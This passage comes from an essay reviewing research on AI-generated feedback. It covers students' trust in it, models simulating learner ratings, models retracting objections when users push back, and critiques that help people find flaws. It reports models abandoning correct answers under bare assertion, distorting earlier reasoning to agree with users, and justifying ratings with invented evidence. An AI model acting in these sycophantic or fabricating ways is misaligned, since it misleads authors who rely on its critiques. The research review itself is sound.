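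People's opinions of feedback may not predict whether they use it. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), trainee teachers received feedback from a model, an expert or another trainee. They made changes in response to 52% of the mistakes the model pointed out. Across all three sources, trainees were more likely to act on feedback that independent coders had rated highly, but their own opinions of it made no detectable difference. This encouraging result suggests that people can respond to the quality of feedback even if they don't report it accurately in a survey.

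*Students' Perceptions to a Large Language Model's Generated Feedback and Scores* (2025) reports that students found a model's feedback on their argumentation essays mostly useful and accurate. The researchers left the comparison with a human grader for later work, so the study shows only that students believed the feedback was accurate.

Developers could save money by asking a model to predict what users would think, but this adds another source of error. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' ratings of feedback on biology questions with those of 321 Japanese high-school students. Students and models rated qualities such as clarity and trustworthiness on the same three-point scale.

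The models tended to overrate detailed feedback. GPT-5's average rating differed from the students' by more than a point in 65 cases, and it was higher in every one. Of those cases, 29 involved feedback written to cover everything the student might need, although this was one of six types. The models also gave high ratings to feedback with arrows and symbols. Some justified their ratings with invented evidence, such as agreement with a teacher's explanation that they had not been given.

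The students' ratings measure what they liked, not whether the feedback was correct, so some of the detail the models favored may have been worth including. But a developer who used such a model to choose between two critiques would probably get the longer one, which takes more time to check.

### Arguing with the critic

When an author disputes a model's objection, the model may withdraw it. Kim and Khashabi (2025) studied such withdrawals in *Challenging the Evaluator*, using multiple-choice questions on logic, medicine, common sense and academic subjects. Eight models answered the questions, and the researchers selected cases where two models disagreed. They then presented one model's answer to the other as a challenge from the user. The challenged model's original answer was right in about half of the cases, and the challenge was right in the rest.

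The table shows the average results for the eight models. The last column gives the chance that an original answer was wrong if the model changed it, assuming that exactly half of the original answers were wrong.

| Challenge | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Chance that a changed answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 55% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 60% |
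| The rival answer with its full reasoning, in neutral wording | 45.2% | 66.4% | 59% |
| The rival answer alone, in neutral wording | 16.4% | 31.7% | 66% |
| Both answers side by side in a new conversation | about 31% | about 56% | 64% |

An assertion without reasons was the most persuasive challenge, changing 84.5% of all answers. It was also one of the least informative. When the model changed its answer, the chance that the original was wrong rose only from 50% to 55%. An author who writes "No, that assumption is fine" and gets an apology or a retraction has therefore learned almost nothing about the assumption.

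Kim and Khashabi noticed that the models seldom apologised and more often discarded or distorted their earlier reasoning to fit the user's answer. When a model withdraws a critique this way, it is harder to recognise that it is merely agreeing, because it gives what looks like a new argument for the writer's view. Writers are likely to welcome that argument, so their confirmation bias adds to the effect of the model's sycophancy.

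The models responded to the quality of the reasons. Another model scored the reasoning in 319 of the cases. On average, the user's reasoning scored slightly higher than the original reasoning when the model changed its answer, and lower when it didn't. But more reasoning also made wrong challenges more persuasive. Adding the full reasoning to a neutrally worded challenge raised the share of right answers the models abandoned from 16.4% to 45.2%.

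Comparing both answers in a new conversation gave the largest net improvement, because it corrected many wrong answers and kept most of the right ones. An author can do the same by starting a new conversation, pasting in the objection and the reply without saying who wrote each, and asking which is better supported. This isn't a reliable test either, since the models still abandoned about 31% of their right answers.

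The results come from multiple-choice questions and from models such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, which are now old. Newer models may be better at sticking to their answers when challenged, as GPT-5.2 was in Chang's causal stories. Unlike a multiple-choice answer, an objection can also be partly right. A model might reasonably withdraw an objection because the author has supplied a missing fact. That fact then belongs in the text, since other readers won't have it either.

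### When critiques help people find flaws

People may still be better off with critiques. In one of the earliest experiments, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models at OpenAI to criticise short summaries. Each summary answered a question about a story or article, such as where the story takes place. One summary described the setting as a medieval kingdom, and a useful critique was that the story was set in the video game Minecraft.

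People looking for flaws in summaries found about 50% more of them when they could see a model's critiques, whether a model or a human had written the summary. Some of the human summaries were deliberately misleading, and people with critiques found the intended flaw in these 50% more often. These summaries are the best evidence that the critiques helped people find real problems, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each one.

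Most of the flaws that people reported with the model's help came from the model. For every ten flaws that people found alone, people with help reported about 15, about ten of them the model's and five their own. The model may have pointed out the obvious flaws before people got to them, but people may also have searched less, as the writers with early access to a chatbot seem to have done.

Summaries are also easier to check than most arguments. Anyone who doubts the critique about Minecraft can reread the story, so a false critique does little harm. An author who reads that an argument "assumes people act rationally" has no such text to consult and must work out whether the argument needs that premise. The 50% gain may therefore be smaller for unstated premises, even though today's models write much better critiques than those of 2022.

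Someone other than the author can also check the critique before the author sees it. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in a large university course. For some essays, the assistants saw feedback suggested by a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Students whose assistants had these suggestions wrote better revisions than students whose assistants worked without them.

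The study compared the checked suggestions with feedback from people alone, which is a much tougher standard than an instruction to revise. No group received the model's suggestions unchecked, so the study doesn't show how well they would have worked without the assistants. The assistants also worked from detailed marking criteria that the instructors had refined over several rounds. Authors checking a critique alone seldom have such criteria, but they could write down what their argument has to establish before reading the model's objections.
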